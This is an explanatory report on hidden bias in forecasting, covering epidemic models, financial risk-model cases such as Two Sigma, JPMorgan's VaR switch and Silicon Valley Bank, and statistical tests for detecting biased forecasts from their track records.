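In January 2021, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, reported that the state's health department may have undercounted COVID-19 deaths among nursing-home residents by as much as 50%. This was mainly because the department's nursing-home figures left out residents who died after moving to a hospital, according to CBS News' *New York COVID-19 nursing home deaths may have been undercounted*. ProPublica reported an official count of about 8,400, so a 50% undercount would mean nearly 17,000 deaths. That is the upper estimate, and the evidence came from only 62 homes, according to Axios' *New York AG* (2021).

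Lawmakers knew that the count was incomplete but not by how much. ProPublica reported that they had been angry for almost a year because Governor Andrew Cuomo's administration would not publish the hospital deaths.

This is a documented case of a misleading count, but there is no sign that it skewed a forecast. The finding concerned the nursing-home figures, not the state's total deaths. A model trained on the nursing-home figures would have forecast too few deaths, and would still have scored well against later figures with the same undercount.

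### Behaviour and the choice of scenario

Forecasters also have to assume how people will behave. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 models, seven of which explicitly assumed that social distancing or other behaviour would change during the forecast period. Someone could lower a forecast by assuming that people will soon become more careful, and users who see only the final figure would not know.

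Surveys are a poor check on such assumptions because people misreport what they do. Su, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Data Modeling in Epidemiology*, cite a Kenyan study in which 12% of people said they did not wear masks, while observers found that nearly 90% did not. Su and colleagues simulated 10,000 people who could lie to a health authority about masks and vaccination. When few people took precautions at the start, the authority got R below 1 by week 17 if everyone who replied was honest, and by week 24 if some lied. If everyone with something to hide lied, the authority did not do so within the 26 weeks simulated.

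The simulated authority accounted for lies by comparing people's answers with hospital admissions, which it could observe. Su and colleagues also tested their method on real US vaccination and hospital data with artificial distortions added. It beat the alternatives when the distortions were persistent or coordinated, but methods that treated the reports as accurate did better when the bias drifted over time. This weakness is important because a bias distorts a growth rate when it drifts.

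As with climate projections, an official can also run several scenarios and publish only the convenient one. Epidemic scenarios often cover months, which makes them harder to check than a two-week forecast. In August 2025, the CDC published two scenarios for the coming COVID-19 season, one with a new variant that could partly evade immunity and one without. Both overestimated the winter peak. The agency had expected a peak similar to or higher than the previous winter's 4.2 weekly hospital admissions per 100,000 people, but the peak was 2.0.

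CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* lists possible reasons for the forecast error, including immunity from a large summer wave, milder variants, and less testing and reporting by hospitals. Nothing suggests tampering, and the CDC published the error itself. But even the CDC, which ran the model, could not tell how much of the error came from the epidemic and how much from changes in testing and reporting.

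### The dispute over Imperial College's code

On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London published a projection of up to half a million deaths in the UK if nobody acted to slow COVID-19. Many people cite it as one of the main reasons for the lockdown that soon followed. Nobody can test the figure, because the lockdown prevented the conditions it was based on.

Chawla reported in *Critiqued Coronavirus Simulation Gets Thumbs up from Code-Checking Efforts* that Imperial did not release the code immediately and that software engineers later called it "horrible" and "a buggy mess". Stephen Eglen, a Cambridge researcher, then reran the model independently for Codecheck, a project that tests the programs behind scientific studies. He did not review the epidemiology, but the University of Cambridge reported that most of his figures were within 5% of the published ones.

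Eglen's rerun is good evidence that the published figures came from the model and that nobody altered them afterwards. It could not show that the model was unbiased, because a biased program gives the same biased answer whoever runs it. He also used a reworked version of the code, although the close match suggests that the changes made little difference. Researchers in Edinburgh ran the public code too. Imperial College London's *BMJ study confirms Imperial COVID-19 projections* reports that they found it produced good forecasts.

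Reproducing a model's results doesn't establish that they are right. Another Imperial model estimated how much lockdowns and other measures had slowed the virus in Europe. Eglen (2020) reproduced all its main findings. But researchers from Lund University and elsewhere argued in Nature that the model had fundamental shortcomings and could not support its published conclusions, according to Lund University's *Model used to evaluate lockdowns was flawed*.

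### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used internet searches to estimate how many doctor visits were for flu-like illness, before the CDC published its figures. In February 2013, *Nature* reported that these estimates were more than double the CDC's. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer and Kennedy, 2014) showed that the problem began well before then, with estimates too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Each week's error also helped to predict the next week's (lecture notes, University of Nebraska–Lincoln).

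The first version of the tool had matched a huge number of search terms to a small number of flu seasons. Some searches, such as those about high-school basketball, followed the same winter pattern as flu but were unrelated to it. Engineers removed the odd terms they noticed, but the tool still partly tracked winter rather than flu, and it completely missed the 2009 flu pandemic, which came outside the usual season. Google updated the tool that year, and the long run of overestimates came from the new version.

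There is no evidence that anyone at Google intended the bias or knowingly left it in place, so it was hidden but not covert. It was also easy to correct. Even three-week-old CDC data gave a better estimate of current flu levels than Google's tool did, and Lazer and Kennedy found that regularly adjusting the tool to the CDC's figures would have removed much of the error. The CDC published those figures throughout, but the tool overestimated flu levels for about 18 months before the problem became widely known.

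### The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub

The CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020. Teams submitted weekly forecasts in a common format, which the Hub archived and combined into an ensemble. By May 2022, the Hub held forecasts from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*, and teams could use any data or code they liked. The public archive makes it hard for a team to change a bad forecast later, but it doesn't show how the team produced the forecast.

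Cramer and colleagues scored forecasts of weekly deaths from April 2020 to October 2021. Their score penalises a forecast range for being too wide and for missing the outcome, so lower is better. They compared each model with a simple baseline centred on the latest week's deaths, which scores 1. The ensemble scored 0.61, the best single model 0.63 and the worst 3.17. Nine models did no better than the baseline, and only the ensemble beat it in every state and territory.

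These models still had a conditional bias, generally forecasting too few deaths when deaths were rising and too many when they were falling. Case forecasts were worse. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, found that during the growth phases of three waves, fewer than half of the reported counts fell inside ranges that should have contained 95% of them. The CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021. As with AI weather models and record storms, such failures could hide a deliberate bias. Reporting guidelines recommend that forecasters evaluate their performance, but Lopez and colleagues cite a review in which about a quarter of published COVID-19 models had not been evaluated.

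Combining models helps less when they make the same mistakes. In *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, Dudley and Eisenberg (2025) found an average correlation of about 0.60 between the errors of the Hub's case models. They calculate that 28 unbiased models with independent errors, each only 5% better than the baseline, could together have cut the baseline's error by 97%. The cut would actually be about 82%, because averaging 28 independent errors divides their variance by 28 but their typical size by only the square root of 28, or about 5.3. With a correlation of 0.60, the cut falls to about 25%, so their main point still holds.

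The models make the same errors partly because they use the same data. Every COVID-19 model now submitted to the Hub uses the same state-level hospital admissions, and the CDC warns that if those data leave out certain groups, the ensemble will too. An ensemble can limit the effect of one team's bias, but it offers little protection against a false count that every team uses.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

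The CDC runs a similar project for flu, called FluSight. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts for influenza* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for FluSight's national ensemble over three seasons.

| Season | Ensemble's error compared with the baseline | Outcomes inside the 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 30% lower | 81% |
| 2023–24 | 26% lower | 91% |
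| 2024–25 | 44% lower | 92% |

Giving more weight to recently successful models often helped, but no weighting method worked best every season. Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*, found that the ensemble ranked among the top forecasts in each of ten seasons. In 2024–25, however, the top single model had an error score 9% lower than the ensemble's, according to a season report by Carnegie Mellon's Delphi Group (2025).

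AI systems now write competitive epidemic models. In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025), Google researchers report that 14 models produced by an AI system beat the official COVID-19 ensemble in a retrospective test covering three forecast dates. In a live test during the 2025–26 season, an ensemble of AI-written models matched or beat the CDC's ensembles for flu, COVID-19 and RSV (another respiratory virus), according to Paper Radar (2026), an automated digest of research papers. These tests measure accuracy against official counts, so they would not reveal errors in those counts.

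The COVID-19 forecasting project has shrunk. An average of 41 models a week forecast deaths in 2021, but CDC's *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts* (2026) shows that only 12 groups contributed to the forecast of hospital admissions in mid-October 2026. Three groups supplied the four forecasts of emergency visits. The ensemble takes the median, which with four forecasts is the average of the middle two, so a single team can noticeably change the result.

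The hospital data also have gaps. In the latest week, 31 states had complete data from fewer than 80% of their hospitals, and the CDC warned that this could affect the forecasts. Between May and October 2024, hospitals did not have to report. These gaps are public, so forecasters can try to allow for them.

### Attacks on epidemic models

There is very little research on deliberate attacks. *SoK* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviews 101 papers from the previous ten years on the security and privacy of healthcare AI. It lists only one attack on a machine-learning model used in epidemiology. That attack used adversarial inputs against a program that sorts virus samples into lineages, which is not a forecasting task. The review lists no data poisoning or backdoor attacks in that field.

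The simulation by Su and colleagues is closer to the subject, but it models people who lie about their own behaviour, and the team writes that it did not focus on forecasting. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that planted a backdoor in an epidemic forecasting model, so nobody has measured how well such an attack would work or how likely a health agency would be to notice it.

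## What has manipulation of financial models looked like?

Manipulation of financial models has ranged from secretly editing trading software to using convenient assumptions that staff openly recorded. A US regulator has found that an employee of an investment firm altered more than a dozen live forecasting models without permission, whereas nobody has documented secret tampering with an epidemic forecasting model. Most other financial cases are less clear, because banks and governments often gain from a forecast that is too optimistic, and the same figure can come from deliberate deception, a self-serving choice or an honest mistake.

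A bias can also be covert to some people but not others. If a bank documents a self-serving assumption and shows it to its supervisors, but gives its investors only the final figure, the bias is still covert to the investors.

### Two Sigma's trading models

Two Sigma, a New York investment firm, trades for its clients using models that forecast the prices of shares and other securities. The firm approved each model before using it and then locked its code. But it kept the models' parameters, the numbers that control how the code behaves, in a database that many employees could edit. An employee could therefore change an approved model's forecasts without changing its code.

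Two Sigma's staff had recognised weaknesses in its models by March 2019, but the firm did not deal with them until August 2023, according to the US securities regulator (SEC, 2025). In 2022, the firm introduced a ticket system for parameter changes, but it failed because nobody reviewed the tickets.

The changes to 14 live models took place between November 2021 and August 2023. Many of the changes set to zero the parameters that kept a model's forecasts distinct from those of other models. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), a summary of its later complaint against the employee, alleges that the altered models effectively copied forecasts the firm already had.

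A copied forecast can do harm even when it is accurate. Suppose a firm averages five forecasts whose errors are independent and equally large. The average's typical error is 45% of a single forecast's. If one model starts copying another, the copied forecast gets 40% of the weight instead of 20%, and the typical error rises to 53% of a single forecast's. The firm also bets twice as much on that forecast as it intended. Comparing the models with each other would expose the problem, but checking each model's accuracy would not, because the copy is as accurate as the original.

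Some Two Sigma funds gained more than $400 million from the changes, while others lost about $165 million. A manager who looked only at the firm's total profit would have had little reason to worry. Our Town Downtown's *Feds Seek to Seize UES Condo from Chinese Whiz after Indictment* puts the gains at $450 million and the losses at $170 million, and reports that the funds that gained included ones in which employees invest. Two Sigma repaid the $165 million to the affected clients and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties.

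This concealed change was the clearest example of covert bias in a working forecasting system. It wasn't a backdoor, because the altered models needed no trigger. Making the change required only permission to edit a database, not skill at attacking machine learning.

### What remains unproven about Jian Wu

The SEC found that Two Sigma had failed to address known weaknesses and failed to supervise the employee who made the changes. The firm settled the case and accepted the penalties without admitting or denying the findings, so no court has tested them.

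The allegations against the employee, Jian Wu, remain unproven. In September 2025, the SEC sued him and prosecutors charged him with wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering. *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, summarises the indictment, which alleges that he changed models after the firm had approved them and tested them on data that misrepresented how they would perform. It also alleges that when the firm discovered the scheme, he made further changes to hide the earlier ones. If prosecutors prove this, the cover-up would be strong evidence of intent.

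Wu's alleged motive was pay. He said he earned $4.2 million in 2020 and $2.8 million in 2021, and prosecutors put his pay for 2022 at about $23 million. A firm that rewards modellers for new, accurate forecasts gives them a reason to pass off an old forecast as new.

Wu denied responsibility for the losses in a December 2023 court filing, in which he asked for the names of employees who had spoken to investors and journalists about him. Mint's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Tweaked Models to Boost His Pay, US Says* reports that he blamed the firm's "abysmally weak controls" and its investment decisions. He also said that researchers commonly changed their own models without approval. The SEC's findings support his complaint about the controls, but weak controls would not excuse deliberate deception. If other researchers made similar changes, it would be harder to show that he meant to deceive.

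Prosecutors called Wu a fugitive when they announced the charges, and Our Town Downtown still did in a later article. There appears to be no public report of an arrest, plea or trial since then.

### JPMorgan's new value-at-risk model

In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can pay their debts. The bank's Chief Investment Office had made the trades in London with spare deposits. Between January and March, the face value of its positions grew from about $51 billion to $157 billion.

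The bank limited this kind of trading with value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio is forecast to exceed only with a stated small probability. In January 2012, the office's trades helped push the whole bank over its VaR limit of $125 million. Executives raised the limit temporarily and, at the end of the month, the office switched to a new VaR model. According to a US Senate subcommittee's 2013 report, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, the switch immediately cut the office's VaR from $132 million to $66 million. This gave the office room to trade more, although its positions had not become safer.

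The new model also contained mistakes. Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error* describes a series of spreadsheets that staff had to copy data between by hand. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reports that an error in one formula lowered the VaR. The formula was meant to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rose from 4% to 6%, the spreadsheet gave 2 divided by 10, or 20%, instead of 2 divided by 5, or 40%. Since the sum is always twice the average, every change looked half as large as it was, which made the markets look much calmer.

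GlobalCapital's *VaR Model Errors Masked Derivatives Losses, Says JPMorgan* reports that the bank blamed a series of operational errors. Nothing suggests that anyone planted the faulty formula, but the people who wanted a lower VaR had little reason to look for the mistake. The modeller worked for the trading side of the office, and the trader he reported to told him to keep pressing the staff who had to approve the model.

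Honest mistakes can add up to a bias when people correct only the unwelcome ones. Suppose a model contains ten errors of equal size, five that raise the risk figure and five that lower it. If traders complain about the errors that raise it and the bank corrects only those, the figure will be too low even though nobody made an error deliberately.

JPMorgan had another reason to want lower figures. Regulators require banks to fund part of their business with shareholders' money, called capital, and the amount depends on risk-weighted assets, a total that counts riskier assets more heavily. In late 2011, senior managers told the investment office to reduce this total. Selling some of the derivatives would have cost $400 million to $516 million, according to estimates in *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules* (Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2013), a letter from Senator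 Carl Levin to bank regulators. The office instead bought offsetting positions, which became the trades that lost so much. Levin argued that banks had manipulated some risk models to understate their risk, and urged regulators to give banks less freedom to design their own models.

Another of the bank's models estimated how much a portfolio could lose over a year in very bad markets. At the end of February 2012, its estimate for the office reached $6.3 billion, more than four times the level of seven weeks earlier. A senior risk manager dismissed the result as "garbage" but later testified that it had turned out to be accurate, and the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs letter presents it as evidence that risk models can work. The estimate came close to the final loss partly by luck, because it described the portfolio before the very large trades of late March. It was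 still a clear warning, and it came early enough for the bank to have avoided those trades.

The case doesn't fit a single label. The change of VaR model was self-serving but documented, since the bank's own reviewers approved it, and the formula was probably a mistake. However, JPMorgan did not tell investors that it had switched models when it reported in April that the office's first-quarter VaR had averaged $67 million. In May, it went back to the old model and raised the figure to $129 million.

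The traders' valuations are the best evidence of concealment. The bank later determined that the traders had understated losses by overvaluing their positions, and added $660 million to its first-quarter loss. US prosecutors charged two former employees over the valuations in 2013 but dropped the charges in 2017.

By early 2013, JPMorgan was using at least its fourth VaR model for these derivatives since January 2012, according to Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss*. The bank said the latest change had made little difference to its average VaR, but each change makes it harder for an outsider to tell whether a lower figure means less risk or just a different formula.

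### Silicon Valley Bank's deposit assumptions

Silicon Valley Bank changed its model's assumption about how long customers would leave their money in low-interest accounts, but not the model's formulas. The bank had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. Deposits that stay for years offset part of that loss, because the bank keeps paying low interest on them while other borrowers have to pay more.

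Bankers measure this sensitivity by duration. An asset with a duration of three years loses roughly 3% of its value for each percentage point that rates rise. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of assets with a duration of three years and $90 billion of deposits, leaving $10 billion of equity for shareholders. The table shows the forecast effect of a two-point rise in rates.

| Assumed duration of deposits | Loss on assets | Offset from deposits | Fall in equity value |
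|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | $6.0 billion | $2.7 billion | $3.3 billion (33%) |
| 2.5 years | $6.0 billion | $4.5 billion | $1.5 billion (15%) |

If the bank's own limit is a 20% fall, the longer assumption moves the bank from breaching the limit to meeting it, even though its bonds and deposits haven't changed.

The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of Silicon Valley Bank's collapse found that the bank had broken its own limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022, managers changed the bank's model to assume that deposits would last longer, which made the risk appear smaller without reducing it. The review called the change poorly supported. The bank's deposits had grown quickly, so it had little history to go on, and customers tend to move their money sooner when rates are rising.

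The bank may have made the assumption in good faith. It relied on a consultant's study as well as its own analysis, and nobody can know in advance how long a deposit will stay. A bank whose customers had left their money alone through years of low rates might have expected them to continue. But managers adopted the assumption when it solved a problem for them, and they also removed hedges that would have protected the bank against higher rates.

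The assumption was self-serving but documented, so supervisors could see it. In November 2022 they criticised how the bank modelled interest-rate risk. The bank failed in March 2023, after it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and customers withdrew about $42 billion in one day. Customers had good reason to leave quickly because most of the deposits were too large for insurance to cover in full, so the assumption did not cause the run by itself. But it probably reduced the pressure on managers to act while they still had time.

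### Do banks' own models understate risk?

Economists have compared banks' risk estimates with later losses, and with other banks' estimates for the same borrowers, because single scandals can't show whether banks commonly skew their models.

The incentive comes from capital rules. Under the Basel II international agreement, regulators let approved banks use their own models to estimate how likely a borrower was to default, and a formula converted the estimate into a capital requirement. The table applies that formula to €1 billion of company loans, using the formula's standard assumptions about losses and loan length.

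| Bank's estimate of yearly default risk | Share of the loans counted as risk-weighted assets | Capital required at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 115% | €92 million |
| 1.0% | 92% | €74 million |
| 0.5% | 70% | €56 million |

A bank that lowers its estimate of a loan's probability of default from 1% to 0.5% needs to hold about a quarter less capital against that loan. One year of losses may not be enough data to show which estimate was right.

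In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig studied German banks' adoption of these rules. The banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so during the transition they held capital against some loans based on their own risk estimates and against others based on fixed rules. In a 2016 version of the study, the estimates used for regulation were 0.5 to 1 percentage points too low. Loans made under the new system also defaulted more often, even though the banks had rated them less risky.

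The 2008 financial crisis does not seem to fully explain the low estimates. Banks introduced the models shortly before the crisis, and a model fitted to calm years would have predicted too few defaults even if its designers were honest. But the crisis should also have made the estimates too low for loans that still followed the fixed rules, and Behn and colleagues found the problem where an estimate reduced the bank's capital requirement. Banks also charged higher interest on the loans made under the new system, which suggests that their lending staff knew about the extra risk.

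*Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) compared banks' risk estimates for large US loans that several banks had made jointly. Because each bank was assessing the same loan to the same company, differences between borrowers could not explain differences in the estimates. Banks with less capital tended to give lower estimates. Across a whole portfolio, banks' estimates of default risk could differ by as much as one percentage point, enough to improve a typical loan portfolio's capital ratio by up to a third.

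Plosser and Santos found that the link between low capital and low risk estimates remained when they followed the same bank over time. This is some evidence against the alternative explanation that banks held less capital because they sincerely believed their borrowers were safe. The low-capital banks' estimates were also worse at explaining the interest rates on the loans, so they seem to have contained less real information about risk.

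*The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) examined trading rather than loans, counting how often large banks' daily losses exceeded the VaR they had reported. Losses should exceed a 99% VaR on one day in 100, or about 0.6 times in a quarter of 63 trading days. After a bank's equity fell, its losses exceeded its reported VaR more often in the next quarter. The effect was stronger in banks with large trading businesses and when the financial system was under strain.

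Turbulent markets reduce banks' equity and can cause even VaR models built in good faith to fail, so low equity and model failures can occur together without manipulation. Comparing banks in the same period removes much of this problem, but a weak bank may also hold investments that lose more than other banks' do. Begley and colleagues therefore looked at a point in the capital rules where the benefit of underreporting changes sharply. They found that banks' behaviour also changed at that point, which is harder to explain by bad luck.

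The three studies are good evidence that incentives bias banks' models, especially since they use different data and comparisons. They can't show that anyone at a particular bank knew its estimate was wrong, because choosing the lowest of several defensible estimates would produce the same pattern as deliberately falsifying one. Supervisors had to approve the models, so the bias is best described as self-serving but documented, with an unknown share due to concealment and error.

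### Optimism in official growth and budget forecasts

Governments can gain from optimistic forecasts too. If a finance ministry predicts faster growth, it also predicts more tax revenue and can promise more spending without announcing a larger deficit. If tax revenue is 40% of GDP and a government overestimates growth by one percentage point for three years running, GDP ends up about 3% lower than forecast, and revenue falls short by about 1.2% of GDP.

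In a 2011 paper, *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, the Harvard economist Jeffrey Frankel compared official growth and budget forecasts from 33 countries with what happened. On average, both kinds of forecast were too favourable, and the bias was larger in longer-range forecasts.

| Forecast horizon | Growth forecast too high by | Budget balance forecast too high by |
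|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.4 percentage points | 0.2% of GDP |
| Two years | 1.1 percentage points | 0.8% of GDP |
| Three years | 1.8 percentage points | 1.5% of GDP |

The bias was worse during booms, when governments tended to assume that the boom would last. It was also worse in countries bound by the euro area's budget rules, which set a deficit limit of 3% of GDP. A government that expects to break the limit can avoid cutting spending or raising taxes, at least for a while, by forecasting a better economy. In a 2013 study, Frankel and Jesse Schreger found that euro-area governments were especially optimistic when their deficits were already above the limit, and that they kept forecasting a rapid improvement that didn't come.

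Some of this optimism was probably sincere. Few economists expected the 2008 financial crisis, and people in general tend to expect booms to continue. But a general failure to foresee recessions would not easily explain why the error grew when a government was breaking a budget rule. The pattern is not conclusive, because a country with a large deficit may also have an economy that is about to do badly. The forecasts were self-serving, but they were public, and anyone could compare them with private ones.

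Chile largely avoided the problem. Its budget rule, introduced around 2000, limits spending based on the revenue the government would collect in a normal year. That revenue estimate depends heavily on the economy's normal growth and the long-run price of copper, the country's main export. Panels of independent experts, rather than ministers, estimate both figures. Frankel found no excessive optimism in Chile's official forecasts, even during booms.

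Other countries have since given the people who benefit from a forecast less control over it. Britain created the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) in 2010 to produce the forecasts that the Treasury had previously made. Since 2013, euro-area governments have had to base their budgets on economic forecasts that an independent body has produced or endorsed. Endorsement is the weaker arrangement, since a ministry can still pick the most favourable figure that the reviewers will accept.

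Frankel and Schreger found less bias in euro-area countries with an independent body that made its own budget forecasts. *Independent Fiscal Councils* (2019), by Roel Beetsma, Xavier Debrun and colleagues, similarly linked such bodies to more accurate and less optimistic budget forecasts. Neither result proves that the independent bodies caused the improvement, because a government that wants honest forecasts is more likely to set one up.

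Independence removes a motive for bias but doesn't prevent mistakes. The OBR spent years predicting that British productivity, the amount produced per hour of work, would recover more strongly than it did. In November 2025, it cut its forecast of long-run productivity growth from 1.3% to 1.0% a year, which lowered its forecast of tax revenue in 2029–30 by about £16 billion. The earlier forecasts had helped governments by making their plans look more affordable, but the OBR published its assumptions and regularly examined its own errors, which suggests a mistake rather than deliberate bias.

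## Can hidden bias be found in a forecast's track record?

A forecast's track record can reveal hidden bias if the bias affects many forecasts, or if it affects only a few and an auditor can work out which ones to examine. The auditor compares past forecasts with what happened and calculates whether chance could explain the difference. This doesn't require access to the model, so anyone with a reliable archive of forecasts and outcomes can do it.

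### The average error

The simplest test uses the average error, where each error is the forecast minus the outcome. Even an unbiased model's errors rarely average exactly zero, so the auditor divides the average by the amount that chance would typically produce:

z = average error ÷ (s ÷ √n)

Here n is the number of forecasts and s is the standard deviation of their errors, which measures how widely the errors spread. An unbiased model gives a z above 1.96 or below -1.96 only 5% of the time, so auditors often use 1.96 as the cut-off for suspecting bias.

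Suppose an agency has made 1,000 forecasts whose errors have a standard deviation of 10 units, and someone has lowered 20 of the forecasts by 15 units each. This shifts the average error by 0.3 units. Chance alone typically shifts it by 10 ÷ √1,000, or 0.32 units, so z is about −0.95. A model that nobody had tampered with would have an average error at least that far from zero about a third of the time.

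The 20 altered forecasts alone have an average error of about −15. Chance would typically shift an average of 20 forecasts by only 2.2 units, so z is about −6.7. An unbiased model would produce a result this extreme less than once in a billion tests. The record therefore contains strong evidence of bias, but testing all 1,000 forecasts together dilutes it.

The formula assumes that each error is independent of the last, which is often untrue. A model that underestimates inflation this month will probably do so next month too. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.5, 1,000 forecasts contain only about as much information as 333 independent ones. For monthly inflation data, *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) uses Newey-West standard errors, which allow more for chance when errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, 20 altered forecasts in a row would give a z of about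 −4 instead of −6.7.

### Comparing high and low forecasts

Errors can also cancel out in an average. Suppose that when a model forecasts a river flow of 900 cubic metres a second, the actual flow averages 1,000, and when it forecasts 300, the actual flow averages 200. If the two forecasts are equally common, the average error is zero, even though the model underestimates floods on average.

The Mincer-Zarnowitz regression, a standard test since 1969, can detect this. The auditor fits a straight line to past forecasts and outcomes:

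outcome = a + b × forecast + error

If the forecasts are unbiased at every level, a is 0 and b is 1. The auditor tests both conditions together. For the river, a is −200 and b is 1.33. The forecasts vary too little if the slope, b, is above 1 and too much if it is below 1.

The regression doesn't help the auditor in the 1,000-forecast example. Suppose the forecasts have a standard deviation of 20 units, and the altered ones are still 25 units above average after someone has lowered them. The slope would be about 1.02, which would look unremarkable because chance typically moves it by 0.016.

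In *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?*, Seong and Lee (2025) applied both tests to the bank's forecasts from 1999 to 2024. For forecasts four quarters ahead, the average error was only 0.13 percentage points, which chance could easily explain. But the slope was 0.42, so when the bank forecast inflation one point higher, actual inflation was only about 0.4 points higher. At shorter horizons, the forecasts passed both tests.

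Seong and Lee then split the forecasts by whether inflation was below or above the bank's target when they were made. Forecasts for one and three quarters ahead tended to be too high when inflation was below target and too low when it was above. These opposite biases had cancelled out in the full record. A simple correction based on the previous error generally made the forecasts more accurate, which suggests the errors were partly predictable.

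The three-quarter result rests on just 25 forecasts, 15 made below the target and ten above it. It could also be innocent, because a central bank sets interest rates to bring inflation back to its target, and its staff may sincerely expect to succeed. They may also want the public to expect it, and the tests can't show which of these reasons shaped the forecasts.

### Probabilities and scores

A probability forecast needs a different test, because a single outcome can't show that a forecast of 30% was wrong. The auditor tests calibration by collecting all the forecasts in a narrow band, such as those near 30%, and checking whether the event happened about 30% of the time.

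In the earlier example, someone had cut a town's flood forecasts from 30% to 18%. Over 200 forecasts of 18%, the auditor expects 36 floods, with a standard deviation of 5.4. About 60 floods occur, which is 4.4 standard deviations above the expected number, so the bias is obvious. With only 20 such forecasts, the auditor would expect 3.6 floods and see about six, which could easily be chance.

A well-calibrated forecast can still be unhelpful. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Auditors therefore also use scoring rules, which reward forecasts for distinguishing between cases. One such rule, the Brier score, is the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

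The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. If the true probability is 30%, an honest forecast has an expected score of 0.210, while a forecast of 18% has a worse expected score of 0.224. Some plausible alternatives are not proper. For example, if an agency scores forecasts by the distance between p and y, a forecaster who believes the chance is 30% does best by publishing 0%. An institution could therefore create a bias through its choice of scoring rule, without telling anyone to lie.

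Scoring rules are better at encouraging honesty than at exposing a rare bias. Cutting a forecast from 8% to 4% could persuade a cautious user to drop all precautions, but it worsens the expected Brier score by only about 2%. In the 1,000-forecast example, the 20 altered forecasts raise the average squared error from 100 to 104.5, which is about as much as chance typically moves it.

### Backtesting value at risk

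Bank regulators require a test of past forecasts and attach penalties to poor results. A bank's losses should exceed its 99% value at risk (VaR) about 2.5 times in 250 trading days, or roughly a year. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of the international standards for banks, calls each excess loss an exception and sorts banks into three zones by how many exceptions they have.

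The Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the probability that a model will fall in each zone. The last three columns of the table show these probabilities for models whose VaR actually covers 99%, 98% or 97% of days.

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | True coverage 99% | True coverage 98% | True coverage 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
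| Amber | 5–9 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

A model with 98% coverage has twice as many exceptions as it should, yet it has a 44% chance of staying in the green zone for a year. If trading results follow a normal distribution, coverage falls to 98% when the VaR is about 12% too low, so a bank could understate its risk by that much and still have a good chance of avoiding any penalty. A much larger bias would be hard to miss. If an accurate VaR fell by half, as the reported figure did when JPMorgan's investment office changed models, the bank should expect about 30 exceptions a year.

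The Committee accepts that no single cut-off works well, because a stricter one would fail too many accurate models. In the amber zone, supervisors increase the bank's capital requirement and can ask for more information. In the red zone, they increase it by more and may ban the model.

The rules also make the test harder to manipulate. Banks have to leave out fees, because steady fee income could hide trading losses. They have to run the test twice, once with their actual results and once with the results they would have had by keeping the previous day's positions. The higher number of exceptions counts. A day with a missing figure is also an exception, so a bank can't improve its record by losing data.

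Each trading desk is tested separately, which helps expose bias that the bank's total would hide. But the zones depend only on the number of exceptions. Five small exceptions spread across a year count the same as five huge ones in a single week, although the second pattern suggests that the model fails just when markets are dangerous. *Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality* (2023) extends the Mincer-Zarnowitz regression to quantile forecasts such as VaR, so an auditor can also check whether VaR is biased when it is high or low.

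### Searching for the affected cases

An auditor who doesn't know which 20 of the 1,000 forecasts to examine can test many groups, such as each region, each season and each kind of weather. But with 500 groups and the usual z-score cut-off of 1.96, about 25 would look biased even if the model were unbiased. To keep the chance of any false alarm at about 5%, the auditor has to raise the cut-off to about 3.9.

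The 20 altered forecasts still easily pass that threshold if they form one of the groups, but they may not if the closest group also contains many unaltered forecasts.

| Group tested | Altered forecasts in it | Average error | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 20 | −0.3 | −0.95 |
| 100 | 20 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| 50 | 20 | −6.0 | −4.2 |
| The 20 alone | 20 | −15.0 | −6.7 |

The search usually succeeds if the altered forecasts make up more than about a third of at least one group tested. If someone biases forecasts for one river only on stormy days, testing each river separately may miss the bias, but testing each river in each kind of weather might find it.

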